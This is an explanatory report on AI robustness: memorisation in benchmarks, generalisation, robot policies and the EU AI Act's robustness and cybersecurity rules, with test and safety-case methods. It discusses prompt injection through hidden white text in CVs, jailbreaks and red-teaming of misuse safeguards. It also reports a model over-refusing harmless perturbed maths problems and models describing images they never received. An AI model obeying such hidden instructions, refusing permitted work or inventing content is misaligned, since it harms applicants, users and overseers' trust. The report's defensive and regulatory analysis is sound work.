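Altering a problem can make it harder, which may lower a model's score even if it had memorised nothing. Testers can instead write new problems of the same difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe GSM1K, a private problem set that imitates GSM8K's style and complexity. A model that does much worse on GSM1K has probably memorised parts of GSM8K, provided the two sets are equally difficult. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that researchers who re-tested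 models with a design meant to control for contamination attributed part of the drop in scores to memorisation.

This method needs many questions. If a model scores about 90% on two sets of 1,000 questions, a difference of less than 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. Each AIME exam has only 15 problems, so a score of 90% across two exams has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Published problems also stop being unfamiliar once models train on them. The 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* were public before GPT-5.4 came out, so it may have trained on them. Private problems stay unfamiliar longer, but outsiders can't check them for errors, and testing a model that runs on a company's servers gives that company the questions.

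### Puzzles designed to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to about 95% in September 2026, though the later figure is OpenAI's own.

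Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the official test uses puzzles that the foundation doesn't publish, and a rule learned from one puzzle seldom solves another. But developers had known the format for more than a year, so they could generate any number of similar puzzles and train on them. A model trained this way would already have seen many puzzles of the same kind as those in the test. CLIP similarly recognised sketches it had never seen because it had trained on other sketches.

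ARC-AGI-3 partly tests these explanations because it has a new format, in which the system has to explore small games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score among leading models at the test's release in March 2026 was about 0.5%, although people can solve all the games. This suggests that much of the progress on grid puzzles hadn't carried over. However, the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't, so the low scores could partly reflect a lack of those skills.

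By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored at least 62.7%. The rapid rise could come from better general ability, training on similar games, or both. A model's score on the day a new kind of test appears is better evidence of generalisation than its score six months later, because developers haven't yet had a chance to prepare for it.

### Wording, typing errors and surrounding software

Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and manages its record of earlier moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that doesn't favour any company's model. The ARC Prize Foundation got the higher score using a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

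The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models from different companies. The 99.9% figure is more informative for a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's tools. Because the two differ by 37 points, a report that gives either one without naming the harness could mislead readers.

Small changes to the text can also reduce accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to questions. With extended reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop of any leading set-up tested. On clean text, its accuracy was nearly the same with and without extended reasoning. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics and least on yes-or-no questions. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes typing errors more harmful, but they used samples of only 100 questions, so small differences between set-ups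 could be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 was also the model that lost only 3% in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, so robustness to one kind of change in the text poorly predicts robustness to another.

### Step-by-step reasoning outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that step-by-step reasoning works only on problems close to the training data. To control that data completely, they trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters using two operations. One, *f*₁, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, *f*₂, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step.

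| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct reasoning | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ twice, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ in both orders | *f*₂ twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ in one order | *f*₁ and *f*₂ in the other order | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the models wrote correct steps but almost always gave a wrong answer. In the second, they followed the order they had learned and still got the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, but they quickly learned a new combination once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data used for further training.

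Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, according to their theorem,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where the two *R* terms are the average losses in the test and on the *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss. If the loss is the error rate, *B* is 1. For test questions that never occur in training, Δ is also 1, and the theorem says only that the error rate is below some number larger than 200%. The theorem thus allows a model to fail on new inputs but doesn't predict that it will. A pocket calculator gives correct answers to sums that no list of examples contained. The last term also assumes that the model was chosen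 before anyone drew the training examples, which isn't true of a trained model.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but most of them used models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, trained only on letter puzzles. Training on just three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely, whereas a large language model's training data contains countless combinations. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends when fine-tuned on the puzzles, but they too are far smaller than today's leading models.

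Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may not capture the complexity of ordinary language. They also note that nobody can measure how far a question is from a commercial model's undisclosed training data. This makes their claim hard to refute for large models, because if a model solves an unusual problem, a defender can always reply that something similar must have been in the training data.

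*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) provides a counterexample, though it is not a direct reply. It describes a small model that was trained on chains requiring at most four reasoning steps and rewarded only for correct final answers. The model solved chains requiring up to eleven steps. This shows that a model can learn a procedure and extend it to longer problems if the training data include enough easy examples. It doesn't show that a model can combine operations in new ways, which was the task in Zhao's first experiment.

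Results from small models also may not apply to large ones. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted a mathematical error in models' intermediate steps. Accuracy fell by 58% for Ministral 3B and 56% for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. The larger models may have noticed the error or solved the problem again from the start, instead of simply continuing from the faulty step.

### Robots in changed surroundings

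A robot's error on an unfamiliar input leads directly to a wrong movement. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tested 17 policies (models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements) on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It applied 22 kinds of change before the robot started and 20 while the robot was working, on eight tasks set aside for testing. The table shows success rates for five of the policies.

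| Policy | No change | Changes before the start | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π₀.₅ | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Across all 17 policies, success fell by an average of 32 points for changes made before the task started and 26.5 points for changes made during it. FastWAM did better than π₀.₅ under normal conditions but worse under both kinds of change. Two policies that the researchers classify as robustness-oriented had larger drops than average in both tests.

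Rewording the instruction did little harm, but this may not mean that the policies understood it. In some demonstrations, a policy moved in almost the same way when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text. It also reached for an object's usual position after they had moved the object. The researchers caution that this behaviour alone doesn't prove memorisation.

Some combinations of changes lowered success rates much more than either change alone. π₀.₅ succeeded 70.0% of the time with one change and 92.5% with another. If the failures were independent, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time with both, but its success rate was only 12.5%. Four other policies succeeded 9% to 13% of the time on the same combination. With eight tasks, a policy that always succeeded at one and never at the others would score 12.5%, so this combination may have made most of the tasks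 nearly impossible for any policy. The two other combinations with similar results included the same first change, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

Extra training on changed conditions helped π₀.₅ on tasks outside that training. With ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, its average success rate across five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of this gain came from trials with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a shifted camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

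### Refusals on unfamiliar inputs

Models learn from examples to refuse harmful requests, so this behaviour can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Claude Opus 4.6's large drop in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* is an example of excessive refusal. The model declined the vast majority of harmless competition problems whose symbols the researchers had manipulated. Attackers often disguise requests by encoding them, so Anthropic's safety training may have taught the model to distrust strange-looking text in general.

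Models can also refuse too little. Gemini 3 Flash did so in Fu's tests, which hid harmful aims in long documents. A typical safety example states the harmful request openly, but in a long document or task, the model has to connect pieces of information that each look harmless.

Less common languages pose a similar problem. A model can learn a language from web pages even if its safety training contains few examples in that language, so its ability to help may carry over better than its tendency to refuse. Safeguard classifiers can also miss harmful requests in obscure languages, as the UK AI Security Institute warned. A fair test would send the same harmful and harmless requests in every language and check how useful the answers are, because a model that can barely write a language might otherwise look safe in it.

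### Knowing when not to answer

A model that can't handle an input could still avoid an error by recognising this and declining to answer. Many methods rely on a confidence score. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence *q*,

$$\Pr[\text{answer is right}\mid\text{confidence}=q]=q$$

A language model's confidence can match its accuracy on one distribution of questions but not on another. Suppose an application shows only answers with at least 90% confidence, and 10% of those answers are wrong. If unfamiliar questions start to arrive, the error rate among the answers shown could rise to 30% while the confidence scores stay the same. Barker and colleagues cite a survey of 19 supervised methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, only 10 of which had been tested for robustness to distribution shift.

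Developers can also add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs and have the system decline the questions it flags. Suppose 10% of questions are unfamiliar, and a model is right on 95% of familiar questions and 60% of unfamiliar ones, so its overall error rate is 8.5%. A detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar questions and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would reduce the error rate among answered questions to 5.8%, but the system would decline 12.5% of all questions. Most of that benefit disappears if the detector doesn't recognise a new kind of question.

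Testers can study abstention without knowing the training data by using inputs for which no ordinary answer is right. In *MIRAGE*, models asked about an image they hadn't been given described one anyway. These descriptions were not noticeably different from their descriptions of real images, so a user couldn't have spotted the problem by reading the reasoning. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that a program would end in an error only 51% of the time. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, policies still made their usual grasping movement after the researchers had removed the target object.

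Stopping is a robot's equivalent of declining to answer. Pausing after a disturbance raised the success rates of four of the five policies tested by 19 to 28 percentage points, almost to their levels without any disturbance, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. The gains are surprising because a pause doesn't remove an obstacle or put an object back, so other researchers should try to repeat the result. The experimenters decided when to pause, whereas a robot in use would have to notice the disturbance itself.

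## What the law requires

A company can usually decide how robust its AI product should be, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires robustness for some uses. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education and credit scoring, or if it is part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device.

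Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has fewer.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 contains the Act's requirements on robustness for high-risk systems. It has five paragraphs:

1. A system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle.
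2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and other methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
3. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.
4. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. If it keeps learning after it is on the market, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
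5. A system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

A hiring tool that learns from recruiters' choices could create a feedback loop. Suppose it ranks graduates of one university too high. Recruiters then interview and hire more of them, and training on these hires reinforces the tool's ranking.

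The third paragraph covers only accuracy, but *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) notes that the Act also requires the instructions for use to include information about robustness and cybersecurity and their limitations.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides Article 15 into eight requirements, six of which address particular sources of risk in AI systems, such as data poisoning. None of the eight sets a numerical threshold. Providers must take account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, so a failure rate that is appropriate for a tool that sorts CVs may be far too high for one that sets insulin doses, but the Act doesn't specify an acceptable rate for either. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions as too vague.

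### Accidents are robustness, attacks are cybersecurity

Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both attacks and distribution shift. The Act separates the two, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Unintended failures come under robustness, in the fourth paragraph, and attacks come under cybersecurity, in the fifth. For example, a diagnostic system has a robustness problem if images from a hospital's new scanner confuse it. Someone altering an image to fool the system is a cybersecurity problem under the Act, although researchers would call it a failure of adversarial robustness.

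The two paragraphs also set different standards. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, while measures against attacks must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues contrast the strict wording on accidents with the first paragraph, which requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. If raising a tool's accuracy on unusual CVs from 94% to 95% took extra training that doubled its price, a provider could argue that 94% is appropriate, but hardly that it is the best possible.

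The same input can fall under either paragraph, depending on its cause. A CV may contain garbled text because of an odd font or because the applicant wanted to confuse the software. The software may fail in the same way in both cases, and the provider often can't tell which cause was responsible. A cautious provider would therefore test for both.

Lawyers don't all use the Act's terms in this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness in Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards. The mention of users matters for jailbreaks because the fifth paragraph protects against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase clearly covers an outsider who plants a prompt injection. It less clearly covers a recruiter who is allowed to use a hiring tool and uses a jailbreak to make it reveal another department's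 files. A court might still apply the paragraph because the recruiter isn't authorised to do that, but the wording is unclear.

### New dates, and a new ban

The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products from August 2027. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. Its reasons include the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

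The amendment entered into force on 27 July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. These dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the Act's core requirements haven't changed, so Article 15 will apply as described above.

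The Act will cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although Legal 500 mentions separate rules for systems meant for public authorities. A provider that sells a hiring tool in 2027 and never changes its design could therefore stay outside Article 15. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model inside the tool would count as a significant change, but there is a good case that it would, since the model performs most of the tool's functions.

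The amendment also added a ban that depends on how well safeguards resist attack. From 2 December 2026, providers may not sell an AI system made to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, these safeguards must also take account of foreseeable ways to get around them "without significant technical modification". A well-known jailbreak would presumably count, while retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals might not. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, but the recitals don't define "sufficiently" either.

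### How harmonised standards work

Under EU product law, technical standards usually supply the detail that a law leaves out. For the AI Act, the process has several steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on particular topics. For the AI Act there are ten, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of experts from industry, research and civil society writes a draft.
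3. National standards bodies and others comment on the draft in a public enquiry, which a formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard matches the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A system that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it. Providers can ignore the standards, but they must then show compliance by other means.

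The work is well behind schedule. A 2025 Council of the EU document gives the original deadline as April 2025 and a later one as August 2026. By early December 2026, the Commission had cited one standard, which doesn't concern Article 15.

| Standard | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June, applicable since 14 October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for public enquiry on 7 May |
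| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In preparation |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | In preparation |

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports the approval of EN 18286, and Digital Policy Alert gives the date from which it applies. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system (sound procedures for developing and checking products). The standard gives no presumption that a system meets Article 15, because a company can have such procedures and still sell a tool that fails on unfamiliar CVs.

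Accuracy and robustness were once going to share a single standard, which a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, calls prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that number as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body, shows separate projects on robustness and accuracy, both of which began on 4 August 2026. AESIA's guide isn't binding, but it is meant to help providers until the European standards are ready.

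The robustness standard may not be ready when the rules for Annex III take effect. EN 18286 was about to enter public enquiry in late October 2025 and took about a year from then to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard could be ready by the middle of 2027, but the robustness draft would have to enter enquiry by about the end of 2026 to meet that date.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces an exceptional measure that saves time by letting a standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so a standard on attacks may be published with a weakness that an expert had already pointed out in the draft. The process has also been criticized for its lack of openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance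 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission in late November to make the drafting more transparent.

### What the cybersecurity draft contains

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, covers Article 15(5). To follow it, a provider has to work out the circumstances in which the system will operate, identify its weaknesses and the threats to it, assess the risks, and choose and test measures against them. The measures for each kind of attack fall into the Act's five groups: preventing attacks, detecting them, responding, resolving the problem and controlling the damage. A separate clause covers threats to generative models, including language models.

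The section on testing covers adversarial tests, red-teaming and tests for poisoning. It has clauses on what testers should assume the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which is too short to set limits for every kind of system and attack, so it probably describes how providers should choose and justify their own limits.

Such a standard would match what the Commission's own researchers expected. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warned that standards might not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every system, or how to measure robustness in each. It said they should instead set clear criteria for choosing metrics, thresholds and protective measures. The brief also said that a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption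 of conformity, so the standards need firm requirements, even if these concern the process more than the result.

The draft explicitly offers no guarantee against all attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a type of system, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, since most published defences for language models have failed against adaptive attacks, and a standard that required one of them could soon be out of date. But it leaves much to the judgement of the provider and any authority that later reviews the documentation.

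### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 15 doesn't apply to a language model on its own. Since August 2025, another chapter of the Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires them to document their models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

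A provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, which includes running and documenting adversarial tests to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and, as *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) quotes the Act, "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

Under Article 15, cybersecurity means that a finished system resists manipulation. For models, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, it is more about protecting the model itself, for instance from theft of its weights. Resistance to jailbreaks falls under the duties to test the model adversarially and reduce systemic risks. Article 55 does not require models to be robust in general, so a jailbreak that produces insults matters much less under it than one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

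The Commission has endorsed a Code of Practice that providers can use to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to write down how they will manage systemic risk, evaluate each model, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning. But providers define the levels of risk they will accept, and the Code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attack.

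The Code is voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign it can show compliance in other ways. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code doesn't give providers that follow it a presumption of conformity.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

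### Who owes what for a hiring tool

Suppose a German software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a hospital group uses it to fill nursing posts. The tool sends each CV to an American developer's language model, which the software company hasn't changed. One applicant hides a line of white text in her CV, instructing the model to give her the highest score.

The tool is high-risk because Annex III includes recruitment. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance considers how much a system actually influences the decision, so having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't necessarily exempt it.

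**The software company** is the provider, so Article 15 applies to it. The hidden text is an outsider's attempt to change the tool's output, so it falls under the cybersecurity requirement. The company might remove invisible text before the model reads a CV, and then test whether applicants could get around this with ordinary visible text. The company also has to handle unintended failures. If the American developer updates its model and the scores of foreign-trained nurses drop overnight, that is a robustness problem, even though the software company changed nothing. For hiring tools, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector.

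Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with an Italian bank to develop a checklist for companies in this position (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The checklist turns Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions. One question is whether the provider has identified events in which a third party's system could cause errors. As evidence, the company could show that it tracks model versions, has a fallback if the model fails, and watches for unusual scores.

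The model's developer owes the software company limited documentation. Punzi and colleagues point out that the authorities get a detailed account of how the developer built the model, while customers get a high-level summary. The developer can also withhold trade secrets. If the model has systemic risk, the file for the authorities includes a description of its adversarial tests. That description would be useful to the software company, but the developer doesn't have to give it to customers.

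Even those tests might not help much, because Article 55 directs them at systemic risks, and a manipulated ranking of nurses is hardly one. So the Act may not oblige anyone to make the model itself resist instructions hidden in CVs. The software company has to make its tool resist them, even though the company can't inspect or retrain the model.

Article 25 partly remedies this by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply. A large customer could use this requirement to demand test results and advance notice of updates, but a small one has little bargaining power against a leading AI developer. Punzi and colleagues doubt that the Code of Practice closes the gap, because its documentation form largely follows the Act's own limits on what customers receive. If one company both developed the model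 and sold the tool, it would have both sets of duties and the gap would disappear.

**The hospital group** is the deployer. It has to follow the tool's instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it uses it. If the group rejects an applicant on the basis of the tool's ranking, the applicant can ask it to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The group can give a meaningful answer only if the software company has explained how the tool produces its scores, and the company in turn depends on what the model's developer has disclosed.

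In Germany, the Federal Network Agency would supervise the tool. The agency could ask the software company why it considered its protection against hidden text appropriate. Until the cybersecurity standard is finished and cited, the company would have to answer without a presumption in its favour.

### The United States

The United States has no federal law like Article 15. The standards institute NIST has a voluntary taxonomy of attacks, but it doesn't require anyone to withstand them. The taxonomy is more specific than the AI Act about language models, since it lists prompt injection as a separate category, while Article 15 names only broader types such as adversarial examples.

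Some US states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements.

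Neither law sets a robustness threshold. California's law requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the values. A developer could therefore comply even if its safeguards often failed, as long as it was honest about its methods and did what it promised. Both laws focus on catastrophes, so they would not cover a hiring tool that follows instructions hidden in a CV.

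## What test results can and cannot show a regulator

If a regulator asks the maker of a hiring tool to justify the tool's protections, the company will answer mostly with test results. Good results can show a lot about accidental failures but much less about attacks, because an attacker looks for the inputs that a random test is least likely to include.

### No failures in 300 cases

Suppose the company tests its tool on *n* CVs chosen at random from those it will meet in use, and the tool handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

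$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 300 cases finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written for surgeons, recommends the rule as a safeguard against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The rule holds only if the cases are independent and resemble those in use, someone notices every failure, and the system stays the same. If applicants wrote the 300 CVs from ten templates, the test may provide little more evidence than ten cases would. The test also provides little evidence about small groups. If 15 of the 300 CVs came from nurses trained abroad, the system's failure rate on such CVs could still be as high as 18%.

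A low failure rate on a random sample does not limit what an attacker can do. Suppose a model that scores CVs always gives the top score to any CV containing a particular hidden sentence, which no honest applicant would write. A random sample of a million CVs would probably contain no failures, and the true failure rate would be close to zero until someone found the sentence and posted it online. A month later, the sentence might be in 5% of applications.

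For attacks, the company can instead report who attacked the tool, what access they had, how long they spent and what they found. For example, it might report that two specialists who knew how the filters worked spent 80 hours on the tool and found three ways to change a ranking, all of which the company has since blocked. This is useful evidence about attackers with similar skill, access and time, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and the specialists might find more ways if they spent another 80 hours.

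### An evidence plan for the hiring tool

Before measuring accuracy, the company has to decide what to count as an error. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never reported it could score about as well. Similarly, a hiring tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate if 5% of applicants are suitable. The AI Act's documentation rules require providers to justify their metrics and to give accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall. For the hiring tool, one sensible metric is the share of suitable applicants it leaves off the shortlist.

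*Lost in Vagueness* recommends that a claim of robustness state which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. It compares two systems that detect disease in medical images. One team tested its system, for kidney cancer, against several adversarial attacks. Another team trained its system on Chinese X-rays to detect signs of tuberculosis, then tested it on American ones. Both are robustness tests, but a good result on one is not evidence that a system would pass the other.

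The checklist by Punzi and colleagues offers some guidance on what to vary in tests of a hiring tool. Its questions cover which CV formats and languages the tool supports, how the provider checked any translations, and whether the test data represent actual use. The table shows a possible test plan.

| Claim | Test | What a good result supports | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy | Random sample of recent CVs, judged by recruiters who can't see the tool's scores | The error rate for similar applicants, within a margin of error | Whether the recruiters were right, and accuracy for small groups |
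| Works for new kinds of applicant | CVs from hospitals, countries and years the company didn't use when adjusting the tool | Accuracy under those changes | Accuracy under changes nobody included, such as a new nursing qualification |
| Works across formats and languages | The same CVs as text files, scans and two-column PDFs, and in translation | Stable scores for those versions | Other layouts, and CVs originally written in another language |
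| Resists hidden text | Prepared attacks, then attempts by specialists who adapt to the tool | Resistance to those attacks and to attackers with similar resources | That no working attack exists |

The format test is fairly easy to run, because the company only has to check that each applicant's score stays the same and doesn't need to know the right score. After release, the company can watch for sudden changes in the rankings or frequent rejections of applicants from one language background.

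A random sample of CVs is a weak test of resistance to hidden text. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs, around 1% of which contained hidden prompts. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the prompts hidden in CVs from working hiring systems contained only data, such as a list of skills, and no instructions. If both figures apply to the nursing posts, a random sample of 300 CVs would include about three with hidden text, and there would be at least a 74% chance that none contained a hidden instruction.

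The company therefore has to plant hidden text itself. *ResumeShield* tests nine ways of concealing text, includes an adaptive attacker, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome, which is what matters to the other applicants. But all its CVs are synthetic, so the company should repeat the test with real layouts. It should also test hidden data as well as hidden instructions, because a filter that looks for instructions may miss a concealed list of skills.

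### Safety cases

A regulator can't tell from a list of test results alone why they are good enough. That reasoning belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from a British defence standard.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse:

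1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties either collect some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

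Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such an argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer's main claim is that the safeguards keep the expected harm from the assistant below a set limit.

The argument starts with red-teaming, in which experts write a representative set of harmful requests and each member of the red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each member has succeeded with after each hour of work. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a separate team's estimate of the time it would take to get a new account to their recorded time.

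An "uplift model" then converts the testers' effort into risk. Let *p*(*t*) be a novice's chance of causing the harm after spending time *t* on it. With an unguarded assistant, the novice gets *Q* requests answered per week, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) weeks, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

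For example, suppose a novice needs 40 answers and could get ten a week from an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards takes 12 weeks in total, he reaches after 16 weeks the chance of success he would otherwise have had after four. The safeguards reduce the risk because some people who would spend four weeks on an attempt would not spend 16. The expected yearly harm is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

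where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the harm from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The assistant's contribution is *R* with the guarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all.

Response time matters because someone may publish a universal jailbreak after release, which would cut *E*(*r*) almost to zero for everyone. The imaginary developer therefore keeps the red team working, pays for reports of jailbreaks and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after all safeguards failed, so a month was fast enough, but it would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

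Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the supporting evidence is expert judgement. The time the red team spent could also overstate the effort a real attack would take, since anyone who obtained a finished jailbreak would need far less time than the red team. The argument still holds in that case only if monitoring detects the jailbreak soon after it starts to spread.

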